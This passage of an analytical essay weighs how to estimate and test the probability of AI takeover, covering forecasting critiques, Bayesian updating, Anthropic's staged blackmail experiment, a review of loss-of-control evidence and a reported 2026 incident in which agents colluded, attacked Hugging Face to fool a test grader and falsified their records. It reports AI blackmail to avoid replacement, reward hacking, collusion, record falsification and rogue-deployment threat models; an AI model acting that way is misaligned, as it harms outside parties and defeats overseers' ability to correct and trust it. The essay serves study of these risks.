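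They also argue that you can't tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate very small risks. In their example, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another is just as good except that they never go below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster errs on only 1% of events, and each error is tiny. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring method, and about a trillion with another.

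The calculation overstates the problem because it mixes the few informative questions with a huge number of uninformative ones. Someone who doubted the second forecaster could check only the events to which that person had given a 1% chance. If none of 300 such events happened, and they were independent, that would be suspicious, since a real 1% risk would produce that result only about 5% of the time. But it would be hard to find 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, which is the reference class problem again. A good record on ordinary questions therefore shows that someone can weigh ordinary evidence, and is a modest reason to take their reasoning seriously, but we can't use it to determine whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth.

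### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on these difficulties to argue more generally against using probabilities of AI extinction in public policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways: from past cases, from a theory, or from personal judgment backed by a track record. They think all three fail for AI.

AI as Normal Technology uses asteroid risk as its example of an estimate that works. Scientists have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extend the pattern to impacts nobody has seen. They can also use physics to calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nothing comparable exists for losing control of AI. The paper calls the tournament forecasts "feelings dressed up as numbers" because the forecasters' reasons were much the same speculation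 that anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet to make computers run faster and kills everyone by accident.

They also argue that the state in a liberal democracy can't legitimately restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that restricts AI has to be able to explain why. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to forecasts of things like AI's effect on jobs. They suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change everything are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

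Much of this is right, and a minister who hears "3%" may well imagine that somebody measured it. But Narayanan and Kapoor are much more suspicious of overestimates than of underestimates. They acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set this aside on the grounds that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That political view gives no reason to think the true number is low. The later check on the tournament at least shows that forecasters can underestimate AI. The essay also asserts that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented that this is a confident claim about a risk the essay considers too uncertain to forecast.

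Readers of such arguments may go on to commit what Alexander calls the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that no one can foresee the effects of a radical technology, that existential risk from AI is one distant possibility among many, and that we should go ahead with AI. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship coming towards Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what to expect from it.

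He also responds to the argument that extinction has a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. That number depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, as it did when people counted an AI's possible goals. The same objection applies to his own rule that anyone totally ignorant about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true. But readers always know something about AI, so the rule matters little here.

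Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy, since they never say that AI is safe. They want governments to adopt policies that would help across a range of possible risks. The fallacy is to accept their conclusion that no number is reliable and then act as if the number were zero. It is hard to do without numbers entirely, and the philosopher Richard Chappell defends rough ones on these grounds in his essay *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think*. Anyone who chooses between two goods has to judge how much each matters and how likely each is, and if they don't write the judgment down, it is harder for other people to check. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that if people state their beliefs about AI progress as probabilities, others can keep track of who was right.

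The defence works best for estimates that look as rough as they are. Someone who says "somewhere between 0.1% and 10%" has ruled out both one in a billion and near certainty, and a critic can dispute either claim. Replacing that range with "3.2%" adds only an impression of precision. Listeners also need to know what counts as a high probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. How high a probability must be to justify action is a separate question, and a policy may be sensible at both ends of the range.

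### Outcomes nobody has imagined

Base rates cover only what has happened, and forecasters mostly answer questions that somebody thought to ask. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is about the catastrophes these methods miss. It divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts who study only the observed ones make a mistake that the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

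Their remedy is to combine scenario writing with insurance. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the people who work out what an insurer should charge for a risk, estimates the event's probability and the damage it would do. An agency adds the result to its total, publishes it and asks for another story. The model is an exercise the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. One year, it asked insurers to work out what they would have to pay if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded on a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, with the wind from the south-west.

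The expected loss per year from a type of catastrophe is its frequency times its average cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that underwriters expect a certain AI-assisted attack once in 200 years and think it would cost £40 billion. The expected loss is then £200 million a year. If an analyst who looks only at history has a probability π of thinking of such an attack, the analyst leaves out, on average, a share 1 − π of that loss. With π at 25%, the analyst allows for an average of £50 million a year and misses the other £150 million.

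Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and the underwriters apart. A person who has spent a month inventing a catastrophe is badly placed to judge how likely it is, while a sceptical underwriter can give a frightening story a probability close to zero. This is sensible advice for readers of scenarios too, but separation may not be enough. The professional forecasters in Istanbul hadn't written the story about Poland, and they still gave it a higher probability than a diplomatic break alone. Underwriters would also need to know which group of events a story represents. In the Atlanta story, they would need to estimate the chance of a radioactive bomb in some large city, rather than the chance of one on that corner on that morning, which is practically nil.

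The gain in the basic model also depends on the assumption that the underwriters' errors cancel out on average. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "reality check" for an event that hasn't happened. They also consider underwriters who are as anxious as the writers, and accept that an inflated estimate could then lead a government to ban something harmless. Insurers in the Treasury's exercise mostly estimate losses, which they can base on property values and medical costs, so there is less precedent for estimating the probability, which is harder. No insurer would be left to pay a claim for human extinction, so nobody would lose money by getting that estimate wrong.

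Some catastrophes will remain unimagined, however many stories the writers produce. Carpenter and colleagues note that the exercise could make this problem worse, because analysts who have worked through a hundred scenarios may come to believe they have covered everything. An estimate for AI therefore needs some allowance for the unimagined cases. That allowance has to be a guess, like the fallback in the formula for a faulty argument.

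## Finding observations that would count for or against the scenario

A scenario that ends in catastrophe depends on earlier events, and people can often check whether those happen, even though nobody could run an experiment on human extinction. For instance, before AI systems could take lasting power over humanity, some of them would have to act against their developers' wishes, get past safeguards, and successfully resist people's attempts to stop them. Each of these could happen on a small scale first. A reader can revise a rough estimate of the scenario's probability as these events happen or fail to happen.

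### Deciding in advance what would count

A reader can do this in three steps:

1. List what the scenario predicts for the next few years.
2. Estimate how probable each of these observations is if the scenario is true, and how probable it is if the scenario is false.
3. Write both numbers down before finding out what happened.

People often skip half of the second step by counting an event that fits the scenario as support without asking whether it would have happened anyway. AI models that write better software fit the takeover scenario, but they also fit a future in which AI is an ordinary, profitable office product. The third step matters because events look predictable afterwards. When an AI agent misbehaves, both worried readers and sceptics think they expected it, the sceptics because software has always had bugs.

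In the following example, a reader starts by giving the takeover scenario 5%. All the probabilities are invented.

| Observation in the next two years | Probability if the scenario is true | Probability if it is false | New estimate if it happens | New estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model does something harmful in a staged experiment | 80% | 50% | 8% | 2% |
| AI agents jointly attack an outside company, though nobody staged it | 50% | 10% | 21% | 3% |
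| Models get better at programming | 99% | 95% | 5% | 1% |

The new estimates come from Bayes' rule. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The staged experiment has a likelihood ratio of 80/50 = 1.6, so the odds become 1.6 to 19, a probability of about 8%. The unstaged incident has a ratio of 50/10 = 5, so the odds become 5 to 19, or about 21%.

The incident changes the estimate more than the experimental result does because it would be more surprising if the scenario were false. Researchers who design a situation to elicit misbehavior can expect some models to misbehave whether or not the scenario is true. In the last row, further progress in programming hardly changes the estimate, but two years without progress would cut it to 1%.

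Five staged experiments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, would raise the reader's estimate from 5% to about 36% if they were independent. If all five put models in much the same situation, they probably share the same flaws, and the last four add little evidence.

### Evidence for one step

A likelihood ratio has to be applied to the claim the evidence is about. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a pathway doesn't automatically support the other steps. They point out that an argument for extinction must also explain why attempts to intervene, adapt and survive would all fail.

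Suppose the reader's 5% came from two estimates: a 25% chance that AI agents will one day work together against their developers, and a 20% chance that they would then gain lasting power. An incident with a ratio of 5 that bears only on the first step raises that step from 25% to 62.5%, and the probability of the whole scenario to 12.5%, well below 21%. Even if the first step became certain, the scenario would only reach 20%, because the reader would have learned nothing about whether the agents would gain lasting power.

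An incident can also affect the later steps. It might show that companies are slow to notice trouble, which would raise the second estimate, or frighten them into adopting better safeguards, which would lower it.

### How to read a staged experiment

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 AI models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known test, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

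Worried readers think the AI system resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, though nobody had told it to, while sceptical readers think the model was completing a story whose plot the researchers had already written.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, makes the most careful case for the sceptical reading. They think AI scheming may well be possible and deserves serious study, but they argue that researchers are repeating mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes human language.

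The projects to teach chimpanzees sign language began with great excitement. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But her trainers had raised her like a child, and they collected her most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would turn up by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild ones, eventually recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

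Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in research on AI scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** People often repeat that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. They seldom add that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.
- **Missing comparisons.** In one study, models instructed to give wrong answers to dangerous questions gave wrong answers. This fits hidden intentions, but it also fits a tendency to follow instructions.
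- **Unclear theory.** Researchers often give a model two conflicting goals and call it scheming if the model pursues the one they dislike. If a model told to recommend one dessert learned that another was better and wavered between them, nobody would call it a threat to humanity.
- **Language that assumes the conclusion.** Some papers state that models "understand that they are scheming", when the results show only what the models wrote.

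Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the blackmail study. By Anthropic's own account, the story blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They conclude that the study shows models can produce blackmail, but not how often models would do so in a less contrived situation. They compare a model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence.

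The criticism mostly concerns the second number in the likelihood ratio, the probability that a model with no lasting aims would choose blackmail. If the story offers only blackmail or failure, such a model might well choose blackmail, so the result is weak evidence of lasting aims. A better experiment would include a harmless way to reach the goal. A model that was merely finishing the story would then be much less likely to choose blackmail, so blackmail would be much stronger evidence of lasting aims.

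The comparison with an actor is limited, though. An actor knows that the gun is a prop, but a model with access to a real email account would send a real threat, and it would make no difference to the executive whether the model was playing a part. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. What a model writes is an unreliable guide to why it acts, but this result counts against the idea that Claude was only playing along with an obvious fiction.

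Summerfield and colleagues concede that the analogy with apes is imperfect, because AI models improve quickly and Nim didn't. They also accept that waiting for every possible comparison might delay a warning too long. But they reject the argument that, because a disaster would be so bad, researchers should count any sign of scheming as evidence for it. They're right, because the size of a disaster may be a reason to act on weak evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

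### A review of nineteen studies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess the risk of losing control of their models. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how good the evidence for that risk is. They took eight properties that published scenarios treat as important and rated 19 studies that had tested for them. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 ratings in all.

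Three authors separately judged each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to, such as deception rather than obedience. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property or only part of it. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. For each kind, they rated the study as reasonable, calling for caution, or insufficient, and the majority decided.

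A study with any "insufficient" mark counted as speculative. A study with at least two "reasonable" marks and no "insufficient" one counted as highly plausible or highly implausible evidence, depending on what it had found. The rest counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies on each property:

| Property | Ratings for | Ratings against | Verdict |
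|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting on its own) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that works in training) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how it is scored) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
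| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and using that knowledge) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

The overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". Plausibility here means "the strength and direction of available evidence, not a probability estimate", so the verdict can't be converted into a percentage. It also summarises the separate properties without estimating how they would combine, because nobody has a tested model of that.

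Only one study reached a "highly" rating, and it counted against the risk. Phuong and colleagues (2025) gave leading models a set of tasks that required situational awareness, and the models mostly failed. The studies that found situational awareness shared a weakness, because a model may recognise a public test from its training data without understanding its own situation. But this verdict is the least stable of the eight. Stricter marking would change it to "highly implausible", and more generous marking would change it to "weakly plausible".

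Strategic deception has the broadest support and stays at least weakly plausible however strictly the studies are marked. But most of those studies prompted or strongly guided the model, which is the problem that Summerfield and colleagues describe. The three raters all gave different answers on only one of 75 judgments, which was whether the blackmail study really measured strategic deception. One marked it reasonable, one called for caution and one marked it insufficient.

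About 79% of the marks were "caution", so "weakly plausible" partly reflects a scale that puts nearly everything in the middle. The choice of studies probably leans towards alarming results, since Uuk and colleagues favoured influential work and null results attract less attention. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The choice of studies and this affiliation would both tend to push the verdict up, yet it was still only "weakly plausible".

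Other limits could make the verdict too low. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, and their failures are weak evidence about what later models can do. No study earned a "reasonable" mark for external validity, and Uuk and colleagues think that studies of the most dangerous properties may never earn one under responsible research practices. To learn whether a model could spread across the internet and resist removal, someone would have to let it try on other people's computers. Responsible researchers won't do that, so the best evidence would be missing whether or not models have the ability, and its absence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

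Accidents can supply some of the evidence that researchers can't responsibly produce, and in 2026 one did.

### "None of the required phenomena"

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper dated 30 November 2025, the management scholar Mohamed El Louadi criticised *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on three things nobody had seen: AI systems that keep improving themselves, systems with "autonomous strategic awareness", and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. None had appeared in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. El Louadi responded to the objection that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence by arguing that people should become more sceptical after so long without any.

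He is right that absence can be evidence. How strong it is depends on how likely the missing events were to have happened by then if the scenario were true. For most of those sixty years, computers couldn't hold a conversation, and nobody who took Good seriously expected them to take over a data centre. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will first outperform the best human programmers in 2027, so even a reader who fully believed it would have expected no intelligence explosion by November 2025.

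Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing none of the three phenomena by then was 90% if the scenario were true and 99% if it were false. Seeing none of them would give a likelihood ratio of about 0.91 and lower a 5% estimate to about 4.6%. The third phenomenon, lethal misalignment that can't be fixed, is also a poor test because it is how the scenario ends, so anyone who observed it would do so too late for the observation to be of much use.

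### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tests in which tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to be isolated from the others, tried to exploit known flaws in software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

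Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the developers of the ExploitGym benchmark had unintentionally included flaws that nobody could exploit. The agents still tried to pass, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the automated scorer, despite recognising that the attack was outside their assignment. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

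The agents also worked on falsifying the records of what they had done. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined, though these were small, obvious trials, and it found no case of an agent successfully rewriting its record afterwards. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), his summary of the findings, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation, reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans"; they were trying to deceive an automated test grader.

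This is much stronger evidence than a staged experiment. OpenAI had staged a hacking test, but nobody had scripted the agents working together to attack an outside company. The incident also bears on several of the properties that Uuk and colleagues reviewed. The agents exploited the scoring of their tasks on a huge scale. They knew they were in a particular test and reasoned about who would read their records, which is hard to reconcile with the verdict against situational awareness, at least for newer models. However, they mistakenly believed in a check that didn't exist, and went to great lengths to evade it.

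El Louadi's claim that nobody had observed strategic awareness is much harder to defend after the July incident. Whether the incident refutes the claim depends on what "strategic awareness" means, and El Louadi doesn't give a test for it. Someone could argue that the agents were strategically aware because they planned, delegated and hid their work, or that they were only searching for a better score. If El Louadi had named an observation that would change his mind, the incident could have settled the matter. The incident doesn't affect his claim about self-improvement.

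Before the attack, METR had written down a related expectation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents inside AI companies could launch a "rogue deployment", in which they would operate on their own without any human knowing or agreeing. The report considers what the agents could do, whether they might try it, and whether safeguards would stop them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The July agents don't clearly fit the definition, since OpenAI had started them itself. But METR had said in advance that agents might attempt serious misbehaviour, so it didn't recognise the risk only in hindsight.

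### Lasting loss of control

How much the incident supports the takeover scenario depends on what "loss of control" means. Uuk and colleagues use the term when a developer can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. By that standard, OpenAI lost control of several hundred agents for several days. The takeover scenario requires a loss that people can't reverse, but in this incident Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of them.

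The agents' aims also seem to have been narrow. They were trying to pass a test, and METR doesn't report that they were seeking lasting power. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by another of the investigators, suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating and hiding information turned out to be useful. This explanation may well be right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the paperclip maximiser also does harm by trying very hard to complete a task. Unlike the maximiser, the agents had no goal that would have given them a reason to carry on after the test was over.

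METR didn't examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the investigation's agreed scope. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of their teamwork.

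The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR didn't notice the model lying, but couldn't rule it out. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, but the explanations of why agents acted as they did are less so.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She lists five things she had been wrong about, including the number of agents, their willingness to make sacrifices for the group, and their efforts to alter records. Compared with known cases of AI cheating from six months earlier, she writes, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She fears that after another jump of this size, agents might secretly establish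 themselves inside an AI company, recruit newer models, and gradually gain control of the company's research.

Her surprise is informative because she already worried about AI takeover and still hadn't expected this. But nobody can measure the distance implied by "50% of the way". The agents had cooperated and broken rules, and they were making progress on hiding it, but they hadn't kept control of anything while people who knew about them were trying to take it back. That step might be a small extension of the others or much harder than all of them together. We can't tell which from the July incident, since the agents weren't attempting that step.

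The incident is therefore strong evidence that capable agents will break rules they understand in order to reach a goal, and that separate agents will help each other do so. It is weaker evidence that agents will pursue aims that outlast their tasks, and weaker still that people would lose a serious struggle for control.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* offers more early predictions than most scenarios because it attaches dates and numbers to its story. For instance, it forecast that in mid-2025 the best AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best published scores that summer were about 75%.

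In early 2026, members of the team graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was very roughly 65% as fast as in the story, and judged that most of the others were on track. If everything after publication in April 2025 continued at 65% of the story's pace, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. But progress in the story speeds up as AI takes over AI research, so an average for 2025 is a poor guide to the later stages.

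It is hard to say whether 65% is a pass, because nobody had agreed on a pass mark. Nearly everything came late, but someone who expected AI progress to stall did much worse. Comparing the two forecasts is more useful than noting the lateness alone, because evidence favours one view over another only if it is more probable on that view. The team also graded its own predictions. This is harmless for a benchmark score, which anyone can look up, but a description such as "agents are useful but unreliable" leaves the grader a lot of room for judgement.

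A fair test would have set a threshold in April 2025. For example, the team could have said it would abandon the idea that superintelligence was likely this decade if progress on its chosen benchmarks ran at less than a third of the predicted pace for a year. The predictions about later stages are even harder to falsify. The team's range for the step from automated engineering to AI that surpasses humans at everything runs up to about five years, so if the step took four, the scenario's date would be badly wrong but the result would still fall within the range.

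High marks on the benchmark predictions would also have supported only part of the scenario, because those predictions are about how fast AI improves. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly and remain under control could have made the same ones. To test the part about losing control, a reader would need to grade predictions about what AI systems try to do. *AI 2027* contains few of these for the period before 2027. Humans keep control in one of its two endings and lose it in the other, so neither outcome would count against the scenario as a whole.

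### Whether such a scenario can be shown to be false

The start-up Mechanize calls such scenarios unfalsifiable in its essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. El Louadi makes a similar complaint about superintelligence. He thinks there is nothing about it to measure yet, unlike harms such as bias and job losses. The charge of unfalsifiability draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false.

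Some believers do reason in a way that nothing could contradict. If a model misbehaves, they take this as proof that AI is dangerous. If it behaves well, they say it is hiding its real aims. Both can't raise the probability, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each result is:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

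In the staged experiment from the first table, the reader had a 51.5% chance of seeing the model misbehave, which would raise the estimate from 5% to about 7.8%. The other 48.5% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 2.1%. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, equals the original 5%. Anyone who would become more worried if a model misbehaved must therefore become at least slightly less worried if it didn't.

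If a scheming model is clever enough to behave well in every test, and so is just as likely to do so as an honest model, good behaviour doesn't count against scheming, because the likelihood ratio is 1. But someone who defends the scenario this way can't also cite the July incident as evidence for it, because a theory about systems that hide their aims perfectly doesn't predict 700 agents leaving a long written record of their plans. The incident supports a different theory, that AI systems pursue goals carelessly and visibly, which does predict that a thorough search will find misbehaviour.

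Whether a scenario can be falsified depends partly on how the claim is worded. "AI will kill everyone one day" can never be refuted, because it has no deadline. "Misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070", roughly the claim whose probability Carlsmith estimated, will be either true or false on 1 January 2071. The claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also falsifiable in principle, since somebody could build superintelligence and everyone could survive. If the claim is true, nobody will be left to record the result, which is a good reason not to run the test but isn't evidence for or against the claim.

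Sceptics' claim that superintelligent AI will be safe is also hard to test, because only a catastrophe could refute it. So if the lack of a safe and decisive test is a reason to dismiss predictions of doom, it is also a reason to dismiss confident reassurance.

Both sides can still say what they expect to see first. Cotra did this to some extent at the end of August 2026, when she wrote that leading agents would probably be able, within six months, to maintain a secret deployment inside an AI company. If tests in March 2027 show that they are nowhere near this, she will have been wrong about something that matters to her argument. But she warns that future agents may hide their actions better, so a lack of reports wouldn't count much against the scenario unless people had searched hard for incidents.

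The takeover scenario would become more probable if agents kept pursuing an aim after their task had ended, deliberately hid from human investigators, or survived for months while a competent team tried to remove them. It would become less probable if companies gave more capable agents more freedom, yet outside investigators who searched thoroughly found fewer and milder incidents each year. It would also become less probable if researchers learned to predict from a model's training what it would do in new situations, and their predictions kept coming true.

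## Deciding what a small or uncertain probability justifies

How to respond to a scenario depends on more than its probability. A homeowner can think a fire is very unlikely this year and still buy a smoke alarm, or be almost certain that someone will scratch the car and still not pay for a garage. Similarly, a reader can think an AI scenario is improbable and still want it studied, or find it plausible and still oppose an expensive law that would hardly reduce the danger.

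The usual way to combine probabilities with stakes is to multiply them, so a 10% chance of saving 50 lives saves 5 lives in expectation. Under expected utility theory, people should choose the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory, but describes challenges to it involving unlimited values, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. All three arise with AI risk, because extinction would be an enormous loss and nobody knows its probability with any precision.

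### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks people forget a basic rule of safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) suggests that the rule needs a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and proposes "big bang, low bar".

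His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. O-ring seals in its booster rockets had failed after a freezing night. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned of this six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours against it. Their managers first recommended a delay, then gave in when NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have expected to lose one shuttle in about 270 years of daily launches, but it lost two in 135 flights.

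Price also uses commercial aviation to suggest how safe AI should be. Airlines make roughly 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, about one per 10 million flights. He calls this rate a very crude upper bound on the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten humanity.

The aviation figure is a crude benchmark, partly because it's a rate per flight and it isn't clear what counts as one flight for AI. Price also switches between the risk people should accept and the risk they should take seriously. A 1 in 10 million chance of disaster might justify a few phone calls but not a ban. Still, the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, which is 12,000 times the aviation figure, so by Price's standard even they should want someone to investigate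 the risk.

Price concludes that people who want to set the danger aside need a much stronger case than people who want to investigate it. He compares this with emergency departments, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. A 2023 editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price objects that the journal's editors could not have had the expertise to be as certain as that advice required.

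His argument holds for deciding whether to investigate a risk, but it is weaker for drastic measures, because taking them unnecessarily can do serious harm, as can failing to take them when they are needed. For example, if a long pause in AI research delayed a cure for a common disease, many people could die.

The precautionary principle has the same difficulty. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The word "cost-effective" means someone still has to compare costs and benefits. A stricter version would forbid any action until somebody proves it safe, but this would also forbid many bans, because nobody can prove that banning a technology is safe either.

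An obvious objection to Price is that his rule would prohibit almost anything if somebody claimed the consequences would be bad enough. One NASA manager made a similar objection when he asked Thiokol, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Price calls the objection reasonable and answers that people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. He adds that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities there are "very far from tiny".

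That deals with the AI case, but the rule still has a problem. If the probability needed to justify action keeps falling as the stakes rise, large enough stakes will justify acting on any nonzero probability, including the probability that a stranger has magic powers.

### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky posed a similar problem with finite stakes. A stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if you refuse.

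The arrows are a way of writing huge numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers with that many threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again. Even if someone gives the threat a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3 expected deaths.

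Yudkowsky was considering how an AI system should reason, and a common proposal is to give simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. But a short description can name an enormous number, so a threat's stakes can grow much faster than its complexity. A system that followed the formula would hand over the money, and would ignore other concerns, even the fate of the Earth, whenever someone made such a threat. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

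Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with much more money. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger then says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any number of extra happy days of life. Pascal gives this a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days:

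$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ quadrillion}}{10 \text{ quadrillion}} - 1 = 99$$

Pascal expects to gain 99 happy days, finds no flaw in the mathematics, and hands over the wallet.

### Ways to keep the wallet

The simplest response is to ignore very small probabilities. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) recommends this whatever the stakes. The philosopher David Thorstad gives Monton's threshold as 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 2 quadrillion, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). Pascal put the chance that the mugger would keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is below the threshold, so he would keep his wallet. But he put the chance that the mugger had powers at all at 1 in a quadrillion, and if he had used that figure for the promise too, he would have had to hand the wallet over. Nobody could tell which of the two probabilities was right by looking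 at the mugger.

A threshold also makes the answer depend on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) tries to improve the idea rather than reject it. It describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, since the worst result is losing a dollar. But every result has a probability below the threshold, so someone who ignored them all would see nothing to gain. The same problem can hide a real danger. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a factory gives each of 60 million people a 1 in 2 million chance of dying. Each person's risk falls below the threshold, but the factory will kill about 30 people.

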